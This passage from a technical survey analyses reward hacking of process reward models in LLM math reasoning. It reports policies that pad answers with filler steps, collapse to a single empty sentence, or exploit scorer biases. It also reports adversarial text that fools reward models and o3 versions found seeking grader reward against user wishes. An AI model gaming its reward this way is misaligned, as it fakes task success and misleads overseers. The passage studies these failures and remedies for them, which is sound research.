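Dalal and colleagues' assumptions don't imply their claim that search beyond this size should degrade performance. With equal, independent noise, the right candidate still gets the top score more often than a random draw would pick it. The formula is better read as the size at which some wrong candidate typically outscores the right one by chance. For accuracy to fall below that of a single sample, the scorer must systematically favor some wrong answers.

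The experiments used 5,975 questions in ten subjects and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One scorer was the model's own perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model. With this scorer, raising the beam width from 1 to 4 lowered one model's accuracy from 59.7% to 54.3% and another's from 42.4% to 38.5%, and left the third unchanged. The standard errors at width 4 were around 3 points, so each fall alone is weak evidence. With a step scorer trained by the Math-Shepherd method, the same search raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points. The tests stopped at width 4 because wider searches required too much computation, so they don't show where the trained scorer would have stopped helping.

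They also traced individual choices under perplexity scoring. In one biology question, the path to the correct answer scored −3.0496 and a path to a wrong answer scored −3.0405, so the search took the wrong path because of a difference of 0.009. In 44% of the 2,770 selections in that subject, the top two candidates' scores differed by less than 0.1.

Snell and colleagues tested much wider searches, with up to 256 candidates, on competition mathematics. At small budgets beam search clearly beat best-of-N, but as the budget grew its advantage shrank and it often fell behind. They sorted the questions into five difficulty levels by how often the unaided model solved them. On the two easiest levels, a larger budget lowered accuracy for beam search but not for best-of-N. On the next two, beam search was consistently better, and on the hardest level nothing helped much.

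This comes close to the test for newness, because both methods used the same step scorer and best-of-N used only its score for the last step. The decline on easy questions appeared only when the scorer also chose among unfinished solutions. The search seems to have exploited the scorer by producing some solutions that ended in repetitive steps that added almost nothing, and others that shrank to one or two steps. Snell and colleagues suggest that on easy questions the scorer is mostly right, so further search mainly amplifies its quirks. On harder questions the model rarely finds the right answer unaided, so guidance helps more than it harms.

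*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds a fundamental theoretical advantage for beam search over best-of-N, which selects among whole answers. It also notes that imperfect scorers can make selection errors worse.

### The same curve in an agent

Training a policy against a step scorer can produce the same rise and fall. Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to play ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The scorer, trained on 10,000 playthroughs, rated each action by how likely it was to lead to success. Choudhury then trained the model to prefer high-scoring actions. After the first 400 training steps, the model's success rate fell from 82% to 70%, while the scorer's reward on validation tasks kept rising.

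Choudhury also trained several scorers on different parts of the data, hoping that they would disagree once the policy started to exploit one of them. All their scores kept rising, so the group gave no warning. The experiment has no version in which the scorer rates only the finished game, so it can't show how much of the fall came from scoring along the way. It does show that a policy can exploit a scorer of single actions even when the task has a clear outcome. (The next section looks at how reward and accuracy come apart when models train on mathematical reasoning.)

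### Limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to select less often. Mudgal and colleagues restricted their comparisons to 10 nats because earlier work had found clear overfitting beyond that. The bound shows how many selections fit into such a budget:

| Candidates per selection | Most nats per selection | Selections within 10 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 51 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 15 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 5 |
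| 64 | 3.17 | 3 |

The right budget depends on the scorer, so 10 nats is only a rough guide. A budget also limits only how far the output moves along the curve. In reinforcement learning runs, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence.

A system can also vary the amount of search by question. Snell and colleagues chose the best method for each difficulty level and, with 16 samples, came close to beating best-of-N with 64. The gain remained when they estimated difficulty from the scorer's ratings, although they did not count the 2,048 samples per question needed for the estimate.

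Choudhury's remedy for agents was to retrain the scorer on the policy's latest playthroughs and penalize the policy for moving far from the version that produced them. Over three rounds, success on unfamiliar tasks rose from 65% to 88%. Choosing the best of 16 actions at every turn raised the final success rate to 91%, a much smaller gain than it gave after the first round.

Scorers trained only on whole answers can give partial text arbitrary scores, so training on partial text should help most where selection is frequent. Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this on dialogue with their filtered prefix labels. In a search that chose chunk by chunk, the labels raised the share of replies that GPT-4 judged at least as good as the unsteered model's from 68% to 74% with a smaller model and from 66% to 70% with a larger one. When the system chose among whole replies from the smaller model, the share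 fell from 69% to 67% with 16 replies to choose from and rose from 72% to 78% with 64.

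## How learned step scorers are fooled by fluent wrong reasoning

Search and training both move a model towards text that its scorer overrates. With step scorers for mathematics, that text is usually suspected to be fluent wrong reasoning, such as "Taking away the eight pencils, we clearly have 36 − 8 = 26", which reads like a correct step but gets the subtraction wrong. The evidence partly supports this suspicion. Rewording an ordinary solution hardly changes its score, but the scorers approve many wrong steps, and a policy trained on their scores alone can earn nearly the maximum score while solving almost no problems.

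### What moves a step score

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested two families of public step scorers. The Skywork scorers, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate the chance of success after each step, so the researchers used the last step's score as the reward for the whole solution. The Qwen scorer, with 7 billion parameters, looks for the first error, so they used the lowest step score instead.

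They started from ProcessBench, a set of worked solutions in which people have marked the first error, and had GPT-4o edit the solutions or their questions in eight ways. Four edits leave the reasoning intact and should not change the score. The other four damage the reasoning or its fit to the question and should lower the score a lot. A second GPT-4o check removed failed edits, and the researchers reviewed by hand the pairs whose score moved by more than 0.5. The mean changes for the two 7-billion-parameter scorers were:

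| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert a baseless assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Delete the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The style edits moved the great majority of scores by less than 0.1, which is a good result. Both scorers were much less reliable on the other four kinds of edit. The Qwen scorer usually detected changed numbers, but deleting the question barely affected its scores. Most of the damage had little effect on the Skywork scorer.

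It is unclear which scorer handles swapped questions better. Tiwari and colleagues write that the Skywork scorer reliably penalises a swapped question, with a typical fall of about 0.8, and that the Qwen scorer largely misses it, but their own averages show a larger fall for Qwen. The test that adds baseless assumptions is also doubtful. One example adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step. The assumption is unjustified, but if nothing later depends on it, a high score isn't clearly a mistake.

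Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, ran a broader test with five scorers and 4,687 solutions to mathematics problems. A language model had written the solutions and then planted a plausible error in the middle of about half of them. The researchers edited the solutions in three ways without changing the final answer: they added steps that restate earlier ones, reordered steps where the logic allowed it, and opened steps with phrases like "Clearly" or "By definition". A solution's score was the average of its step scores. The last three columns show how often an edit raised that score by more than a tenth of its original value.

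| Scorer | Correlation with correctness, unedited | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.38 | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.43 | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| RLHFlow | 0.10 | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Skywork | 0.41 | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 0.40 | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |

Confident phrases had the smallest effect on every scorer except RLHFlow, whose scores barely track correctness. They also lowered the correlation between scores and correctness by at most 0.02. These results give little support to the simple suspicion that sounding sure raises the score. Restating and reordering had much larger effects, and restating raises scores largely because they are averaged.

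The threshold makes some of these effects look bigger than they are, since a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts as inflation. The first column is more worrying than the others, because a correlation of 0.4 means correctness accounts for only about 16% of the variation in scores, before anyone has tampered with the solutions.

### Training on step scores alone

Optimisation selects edits because they raise a particular scorer's output, whereas hand-made edits are not chosen that way. When Tiwari and colleagues searched directly for 100 extra tokens that raise the score of flawed solutions, the small Skywork scorer's average rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The larger Skywork scorer's average rose only from 0.29 to 0.35, and the Qwen scorer's fell.

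Their training runs used ordinary reinforcement learning without any such search. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which computes each answer's advantage by comparing it with the other answers to the same question. The questions came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for school students with two papers of 15 problems each. The reward came only from a step scorer, and no program checked the final answers.

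With the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and peaked at 3 to 4%. This reward is supposed to be the probability of success, so by the end it was at least 20 times too high.

With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every question with the single sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The sentence contains no error, so its lowest step score is perfect. The policy got this reward by stopping early more than by fluent reasoning, because the sentence contains no reasoning.

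The Skywork run matches the original suspicion more closely. Tiwari and colleagues described its answers as elaborate but flawed, and tried to measure how much of the reward came from style.

### How much of the gain is style

They took the trained policy's answers to the 2025 AIME problems, which it had not trained on, and rephrased them while keeping the mathematics the same. If the policy had learned to reason better, they argued, rephrasing should leave the score alone. If it had learned a style that the scorer favours, rephrasing should remove part of the gain. The average rewards were:

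| Answers | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Policy before training | 0.246 |
| Policy after training, rephrased | 0.472 |
| Policy after training, as written | 0.641 |

Training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing lowered it to 0.472, which removed 43% of the gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute that 43% to style and the remaining 57% to content.

Nobody rephrased the untrained policy's answers as a control, though, so it is unknown how much rephrasing alone lowers the score. In the earlier test it lowered scores by 0.02 on average, but that was with the larger Skywork scorer. If the small scorer's scores fall by the same amount on ordinary answers, the share due to style drops to 38%, and if they fall by 0.05, it drops to 30%. The estimated style share could also be too low, because the rephrasing model writes fluent prose of its own, which the scorer may also score highly. In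 that case, some of the style effect survives the rephrasing and is counted in the 57%.

The 57% attributed to "content" includes everything that a paraphrase keeps, such as the number of steps, advanced-looking methods and a confident final answer. Very little of it can be better mathematics, because accuracy barely moved during training. The 43% is best read as a rough estimate of how much of the gain, almost all of it unearned, depends on wording.

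This looks inconsistent with the finding that style edits change scores by less than 0.1. Part of the explanation may be that the edits were tested on the 7-billion-parameter scorers, while the training run used the small one. But both results can also hold for the same scorer. Rewording an ordinary solution changes its style in an arbitrary direction, and most directions don't affect the score. Training shifts the policy's writing in the directions that do, so rewording its solutions can then change their scores by undoing that shift.

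The small scale of the experiment matters more than the missing control. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solves almost none of these problems, and when all the answers to a question are wrong, the scores only rank wrong answers against each other. Training therefore reinforced almost entirely traits other than correctness. A policy that already solved half of its questions would often have right and wrong answers in the same group, and even a scorer with a correlation of 0.4 would then sometimes push it in a useful direction. So the run is close to a worst case. It shows that these scorers aren't enough to train a policy on problems far beyond its ability, but it is weak evidence about how fast a stronger policy would go wrong, or whether it would.

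### Why a wrong approval costs more than a wrong rejection

A step scorer can make two kinds of mistake, approving a wrong step or rejecting a right one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, argue that wrong approvals do far more damage, and that current scorers are prone to exactly these. *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark of step-level errors, had already found that many open scorers lean towards approval. On that benchmark the error rates were:

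| Scorer | Wrong steps approved | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonEval-7B | 79% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69% | 5% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 17% |
| GenPRM-7B | 26% | 48% |

Agrawal and colleagues attribute step scorers' bias towards approval partly to the training data. In PRM800K, a large collection of human step labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the complete solutions are. One wrong step makes a solution wrong, and several correct steps usually come before it. A scorer that learns to match these labels one at a time therefore does well by approving steps when it is unsure.

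Their argument for the asymmetry begins with best-of-N. Suppose a share $p$ of the model's answers is right, and a scorer that only approves or rejects makes two kinds of error. It approves a wrong answer with probability $\alpha$ and rejects a right one with probability $\beta$. The system writes N answers and picks one of the approved ones. When N is large, there is almost certainly at least one approved answer, so the pick is right as often as approved answers are right:

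$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha}$$

If the scorer never approves a wrong answer, $\alpha$ is zero and the expression equals 1, whatever $\beta$ is. If it sometimes does, the expression stays below 1 however many answers the system writes. For a model that is right 20% of the time, a scorer that approves 69% of wrong answers and never rejects a right one can raise accuracy only to 27%. A scorer that rejects 69% of right answers and never approves a wrong one requires more computation, but it raises accuracy to about 69% with 16 answers and 99% with 64.

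The theorem simplifies the systems it describes. Real scorers give graded scores, and best-of-N picks the highest, so accuracy with many samples depends on how many wrong answers score at the very top of the range. Accuracy can therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives. The formula also applies to complete answers, while the error rates in the table are for steps.

For training, Agrawal and colleagues point to the known solution of the objective with a KL penalty, in which the best policy multiplies each step's original probability by

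$$\exp\left(\frac{\text{score}}{\text{penalty weight}}\right)$$

At a weight of 0.1, a wrong step that scores 0.9 when it deserves 0.2 becomes about 1,100 times more likely than it should be, relative to the other options. The formula makes a right step that scores 0.2 when it deserves 0.9 less likely by the same factor. But the two errors have different effects over many rounds. The policy can work around a wrong rejection because it needs only one correct continuation that the scorer accepts. A wrongly approved step becomes more frequent in the next batch, where it earns approval again, and there are many more wrong ways to write a step than right ones.

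Agrawal and colleagues write that wrong rejections do not directly harm the policy. With step scoring, that holds if the system can try again after a rejection, but not if one rejected step makes the whole solution fail, as it does when a solution is scored by its lowest-scoring step. GenPRM rejects 48% of correct steps. If its errors were independent, a correct ten-step solution would pass without a rejection about once in 660 tries. A policy trained that way would have a strong incentive to write fewer steps.

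As with step scorers, checks on complete answers can be more reliable when they reject than when they approve. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) had a language model check solutions to Olympiad problems. They found that 96 to 97% of the answers it rejected were wrong, but so were 44 to 46% of those it approved. They describe wrong approvals as attractors in training, because any shortcut that passes the check is directly reinforced. They therefore train only on the rejections, making rejected answers less likely and leaving approved ones alone.

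Averaged over five benchmarks, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 52.9% of problems at least once in 16 attempts when trained with the proposed method, compared with 48.9% after ordinary GRPO and 46.9% without training. Even ordinary GRPO, which rewarded wrong approvals, therefore helped a little. Most of the improvement came from code and logic puzzles, where a program decides what to reject. With the language model as checker, the 4-billion model gained less than a point over GRPO and an 8-billion model lost half a point. That case is the most similar to a learned step scorer, and the method has not yet shown much benefit there.

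### Making the scorer harder to fool

Agrawal and colleagues' own remedy, PRISM, trains the scorer to compare steps instead of judging each one separately. The scorer sees two possible next steps after the same prefix, one right and one wrong, and learns to score the right one higher, using the same loss as a reward model that compares whole answers. Some of the wrong steps come from human labels. Others are later steps taken from the same solution, which need no new labels. After "3 × 12 = 36", for example, "The answer is 28" would be a bad next step because it comes too early. Training starts with pairs that the scorer already separates easily and moves on to closer ones.

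On PRMBench this cut the share of wrong steps the Qwen scorer approved from 69.3% to 47.1%, but the share of right steps it rejected rose from under 5% to 12.7%, a trade-off Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge. The trick with later steps probably contributes to the trade-off, because a true statement that skips some working counts as wrong. On ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first error, the F1 score changed little overall after the last stage of training, going from 81.8 to 82.4 on grade-school problems and from 66.7 to 64.8 on Olympiad problems.

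They also trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters against each scorer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the policy trained with PRISM solved 42.5% and the one trained with the original Qwen scorer solved 31.2%. The PRISM policy led by 1.6 points on harder competition problems and did slightly worse on two of the six tests. The results don't include the untrained policy, so training with PRISM may have improved the policy more than the original scorer did, or only damaged it less.

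Another approach is to find the exploits and train on them. In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) took correct solutions to grade-school problems and searched for edits that made the final answer wrong while raising the score. They used five types of edit, such as adding confident-sounding checks that verify nothing, at five strengths each, and kept the worst exploit of each kind. Then they fine-tuned the Qwen scorer to rank the originals above the edited versions. In a second round of attacks, the success rate fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, and the largest score increase fell from 0.33 to about 0.2. The scorer was no worse at picking the best of four answers.

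The share of attack types a developer has found and fixed provably puts no limit on the severity of the worst one left. In a simulation with 576 types of known severity, fixing 96% of them still left one with 62% of the original maximum severity, and training keeps pushing the policy toward it.

Inflated scores are hard to detect as they occur. Shihab and colleagues tried three simple detectors on the Math-Shepherd scorer. The best one used the lower of two ratings, one from the scorer and one from a separate language model. It flagged 19% of solutions with restated steps and 34% of those with reordered steps, at a false-alarm rate of 5 to 6%. Another detector, which looked for unusual scores, flagged none of the edited solutions because their scores fell within the normal range for honest ones.

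### What scoring every step adds

Scorers of whole answers are at least as easy to fool. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, optimised text against a reward model that led a public benchmark. The resulting texts were plainly gibberish to a human reader, yet they outscored GPT-5's answers to the same prompts 97.6% of the time in one version of the experiment and every time in another. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy earned its reward when a second model gave favourable answers to questions about its solutions. After long training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Adding reference answers to the evaluator's prompt for only 1% of the questions prevented the drop in accuracy.

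Training may also teach a model to seek reward in general, rather than only to exploit one scorer. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found that later versions of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, increasingly did what they had been led to believe a grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. They did not test prefix scorers, so it is unknown whether grading every step would strengthen or weaken this tendency.

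The runs by Tiwari and colleagues give the same result on the test for newness. In the Skywork run the reward was the score at the last step, so in effect the scorer read each answer once, at the end, and the elaborate wrong answers still fooled it. The Qwen scorer would also give the lone opening sentence the same 1.0 in a single reading, because that sentence is the only step. Neither exploit depends on scores for unfinished text, although both depend on a scorer that learned to judge steps.

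Step scoring creates more opportunities for a wrong approval to affect the result. Suppose a search offers four wrong continuations of a prefix, along with some right ones, to a scorer that approves 69% of wrong steps. If the errors are independent, the chance that it approves at least one of the four is 99%. At PRISM's 47%, it is still 92%. The search may then continue from the wrong step and never return to the right ones, whereas a scorer that reads only finished answers can still choose a different solution. In training, a step score can also reinforce the wrong step where it occurs, even when the final answer would have received no reward.

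Scoring more steps can also help. If a single rejected step is enough to reject an answer, a wrong answer with three separate errors has to get all three past the scorer, and at 69% each the chance of that is only 33%. The effect of scoring every step therefore depends heavily on how the system uses the scores. Shihab and Afrin provide the most direct evidence, because they kept the Qwen scorer fixed and changed only how its step scores were combined into one number. When they averaged the scores, padding with confident but empty steps produced 44 wrong answers that outscored the correct originals, by as much as 0.294. When they used the lowest score, padding produced only one. The size of the problem also varies a lot between scorers, since the largest gain on the RLHFlow scorer was only 0.005.

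## Adding up step scores: why padding pays and how to bound it

Under the sum-form, the standard rule in reinforcement learning, every step with a positive score raises an answer's total, so a policy can get a higher total just by writing more of them.

### Filler that outscores an answer

Gao and colleagues (2024) gave the first detailed account of a policy that learned to do this. Their 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 24.90% of the MATH test problems before training. Five epochs of training with an outcome reward alone raised that to 30.58%. When they added the summed step scores to the outcome reward, accuracy fell to 11.16% after one epoch. They reported the first-epoch figure because performance degraded badly in later epochs.

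The trained policy padded its answer to a question asking for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 and so on. The answer began with headings such as "Understand pattern" (score 0.98), "Establish formula" (0.96) and "Solve" (0.93), with no mathematics under them. It ended with lines like "Step ready" (0.12) and "Step nothing" (0.13). Its return was 146.42. No step can score above 1 and a correct final answer added only 5, so the answer must have had more than 140 steps.

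The scorer gave the padding a very poor mark, 0.12. But because the step scores are added up, any step that scores above 0 raises the total.

*ProRL* (2026) proves a general version of this for recommender systems that plan a path of suggestions. Suppose a policy stops after each step with probability $p$, and step $t$ earns $\mu_t$ on average. With a limit of $L$ steps, the expected return is

$$J(p) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \mu_t (1-p)^{t-1}$$

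If every $\mu_t$ is positive, $J$ rises whenever $p$ falls, so training pushes the stopping probability towards zero and the path grows to the limit regardless of its quality. If every $\mu_t$ is 0.9 and there is no limit, $J = 0.9/p$. A policy that writes four steps on average then has an expected total of 3.6, and one that writes twenty has an expected total of 18.

A sum also measures the wrong thing for mathematics, because a proof needs every step to be correct. *The Critical Horizon* (2026), a study of inspection in multi-stage work, contrasts the expected number of correct steps with the probability that all of them are correct. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the expected number of correct steps is 99, but the chance that all 100 are correct is about 37%.

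A padded answer can still be correct, and the highest-scoring answer under Gao and colleagues' objective is a correct solution followed by filler up to the length limit. But at their weights, a handful of filler steps adds as much reward as a correct answer, and once returns pass 100, the number of steps accounts for nearly all the differences in return between answers. The KL penalty does little to limit padding, because at its weight of 0.1, one filler step scored 0.9 offsets the penalty for 9 nats of drift.

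This exploit passes the test for newness because the same scorer, applied only once at the end, would have given the answer a score close to the 0.13 for "Step nothing", not 146.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw the same behavior with two other step scorers and a 7-billion-parameter math model, this time without any outcome reward. Rewards climbed quickly while accuracy fell. Answers became very long, and their repetition score, on a scale from 0 to 1, came close to 1.

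### Why length penalties and averages fall short

The obvious response is to penalize length. Gao and colleagues tested this on solutions to a word problem about baseball cards. They padded the solutions by adding nonsense steps such as "Step done" and "Step end", repeating a middle step, or repeating the closing sentence. Then they compared each padded solution's return with the original's. A sound rule should never give the padded one a higher return.

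Under a length penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for each step, the padded solution could score higher than the unpadded one in all three cases. The penalty deters filler only if it exceeds the filler's score. If filler scores 0.9 and the penalty is 0.5, each filler step still adds 0.4 to the total. With a penalty of 0.95, filler would lower the total, but so would an honest step that scores 0.9, and the policy would do best by writing as few steps as possible.

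Length normalisation divides the total by the number of steps to give the mean score. The mean handled nonsense steps and repeated middle steps better than the total did, but it still scored the padded solution higher once the closing sentence had been repeated often enough. This is probably because "The answer is 110" scores above the solution's average, so each copy raises the average. The mean can't exceed 1, which limits the gain, but padding can still raise the score without improving the solution.

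These tests compared returns on doctored text and involved no training. Gao and colleagues did train one policy with standardised step scores. It reached 29.66% after two epochs but fell to 12.36% after five, so a short run would not have revealed the problem.

### The same scores under five rules

Gao and colleagues propose two other rules. Write $r_k$ for the score of step $k$ and $K$ for the number of steps. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

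$$\text{clip}_k = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0)$$

A step that scores at or above the threshold adds nothing to the total, and a weaker step lowers it. This is a length penalty of η per step, with each step's net score capped at zero, so no step can raise the total.

Delta pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. It drops the last step's score, on the grounds that the outcome reward is enough guidance there:

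$$d_k = \begin{cases} r_k - r_{k+1} & \text{if } k < K-1 \\ r_{K-1} & \text{if } k = K-1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k = K \end{cases}$$

To compare the rules, take three invented answers to one question:

- **A** is correct, with four steps that score 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9.
- **B** is wrong, with twenty filler steps that score 0.9 each.
- **C** is wrong, with a single empty step that scores 0.99.

The next table gives each answer's total under five rules. The Clip threshold is 0.9, and the outcome reward adds 1 to the correct answer's total.

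| Rule | A | B | C | Highest on step scores alone | A with outcome reward | Highest with outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.5 | 18 | 0.99 | B | 4.5 | B |
| Mean | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.99 | C | 1.875 | A |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.99 | C | 1.8 | A |
| Clip | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | B and C tie | 0.9 | A |
| Delta | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | A and B tie | 1.9 | A |

Under the sum, the filler scores highest even when the correct answer gets its outcome reward. The other four rules all stop B from gaining by its length, but none of them ranks A alone at the top on step scores. The mean and the minimum rank the empty answer first, because its single unobjectionable step has no lower-scoring steps alongside it. Delta gives that answer nothing, since its only step is also its last, but it can't separate A from B, because in both cases the total is just the first step's score.

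With the mean, the minimum or Delta, the total step reward of two answers can differ by at most 1, so any outcome reward above 1 always ranks a correct answer above a wrong one. Clip doesn't guarantee this because its total penalty has no limit. With an outcome reward of 1, a correct answer with twelve steps scored 0.8 would get −1.2 from its steps and −0.2 overall, below the 0 an empty answer gets. With Gao and colleagues' outcome weight of 5, a correct answer would score below an empty one only if it had more than 50 such steps.

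Their training runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model broadly agree with the table. Greedy accuracy is the model's accuracy when it picks its most probable token each time, and sampled accuracy is its accuracy when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities.

| Reward | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 24.90% | 16.79% |
| Outcome alone | 30.58% | 27.05% |
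| Outcome + summed scores (epoch 1) | 11.16% | 14.68% |
| Outcome + Clip | 30.30% | 28.40% |
| Outcome + Delta | 30.68% | 27.96% |
| Outcome + Clip, then Delta | 31.44% | 28.20% |

Clip and Delta clearly stop the collapse, but it is less clear whether step scores then add anything useful. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on six models, with Clip and Delta combined. Relative to the outcome reward alone, greedy accuracy on MATH changed by between −0.4 and +0.9 points, which could easily be noise. Sampled accuracy rose for all six models, by 0.4 to 1.8 points, so there is probably a small real gain.

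### What Delta's update rewards

Delta's appeal is that its rewards cancel. At step $k$, before the last step, the reward-to-go is

$$(r_k - r_{k+1}) + (r_{k+1} - r_{k+2}) + \dots + (r_{K-2} - r_{K-1}) + r_{K-1} = r_k$$

Each score after $r_k$ is subtracted once and added once, so the sum is $r_k$. For answer A, Delta's rewards are 0, 0.1, 0.8 and 0, and the reward-to-go at the four steps is 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. With a weight α on the step scores and an outcome reward $o$, each step before the last gets credit $\alpha r_k + o$, and the last step gets $o$. Later scores don't affect a step's credit, so a policy can't raise an early step's credit by adding filler after it.

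Gao and colleagues present this as the policy gradient for the Delta reward, but it differs from the gradient of Delta's total return. For an answer with at least two steps, that total is $\alpha r_1 + o$, so its gradient would credit every step with the outcome and only the first step with a step score. Their update also credits step 2 with $r_2$, step 3 with $r_3$ and so on.

The mismatch comes from using the reward-to-go instead of the whole return. This shortcut normally leaves the average gradient unchanged. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to its teaching notes on reinforcement learning, proves that rewards from before an action drop out of the gradient on average. The proof relies on those rewards being fixed by the time the policy acts, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the actions the policy might take, and multiplying it by a constant keeps that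 average at zero.

Delta breaks this condition. Its reward at step $k-1$ is $r_{k-1} - r_k$, which depends on what the policy writes at step $k$. Dropping that reward at step $k$ as "past" drops a real consequence of the step. If the update kept it, the rewards from steps 1 to $k-1$ would add $r_1 - r_k$, and the credit at step $k$ would be

$$r_k + (r_1 - r_k) = r_1$$

This doesn't depend on step $k$, so an exact gradient would give the policy no information about any step after the first. Delta provides step-by-step feedback only because its update omits part of the gradient.

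So the bound on Delta's total return doesn't fully protect against padding. Suppose the pencil answer has reached 28, and the policy can either write its closing step or put two filler steps before it. The closing step gets credit $o$. The filler steps, if they score 0.9, each get $0.9\alpha + o$. The total return is the same either way, because a high-scoring filler step lowers the previous step's reward by exactly as much as it adds. But the update doesn't include that loss, so it makes the filler more probable.

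In practice Delta stayed stable for five epochs, so the incentive must have been weak next to an outcome reward of 5. Applying Clip first removes it, because filler scoring at or above the threshold then gets zero, as the closing step does. That may be why combining the two gave the best greedy accuracy, although a lead of less than a point in one run is weak evidence.

Other experiments also show that step credits can do harm even when their total is bounded. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, cut each answer at fixed points and estimated the chance of success from each cut by sampling continuations. They turned these estimates into step credits and centered them within each answer, so that they summed to zero. The resulting updates still lay mostly in directions that no reweighting of whole answers can produce. With a small weight on the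 credits, accuracy stayed within 3 points of outcome-only training, but with a weight of 5 it ended 12.4 points lower. Padding wasn't the cause, since the answers stayed about as long as before. The policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as in the runs with a small weight, which suggests over-optimisation.

### Crediting only the weakest step

To choose the best of several finished solutions at test time, many systems rate each one by its lowest step score. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that training should optimise the same quantity, and call their method PURE.

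Let $w$ be the step with the lowest score in an answer of $n$ steps. The min-form credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

Steps up to the worst one share its score because they led to it, and later steps get nothing. Padding earns no extra reward because adding a step can never raise the minimum score.

To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE changes the rewards and keeps the usual sum. It multiplies each score by a softmax weight that is largest for the lowest score:

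$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{-r_j/T}} \; r_i$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the worst step and the sum of the new rewards equals the minimum. Cheng and colleagues used $T = 0.1$.

They illustrate the difference with a nine-step answer from training. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. Their scorer can give negative scores. The table shows the credit for each step before any baseline is subtracted. The last column applies their formula at the temperature they used in training, but their illustration uses $T = 1$.

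| Step | Score | Sum-form | Min-form, T = 1 | Min-form, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
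| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum-form rewards planning and punishes attempts to solve the problem. PURE's baseline is the same for every token in an answer, so it doesn't close the gap between early and late steps. Over many rounds the policy learns to plan and never calculate, a failure that Cheng and colleagues call "only thinking, not solving". In one example, the policy was asked to compute 1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°, which equals 12. It wrote seven steps about which identities to use, the last of which proposed adding the results, but it never calculated any of them. A scorer that looks for errors finds little wrong with such an answer, because it contains no calculations that could be wrong.

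Under the min-form, every step gets negative credit, as it would with an outcome reward for a wrong answer. At the temperature used in training, though, the steps before the first mistake get almost the same credit as the mistake itself. The min-form's main effect here is to stop good planning from getting positive credit when the solution fails.

### How well the minimum holds up

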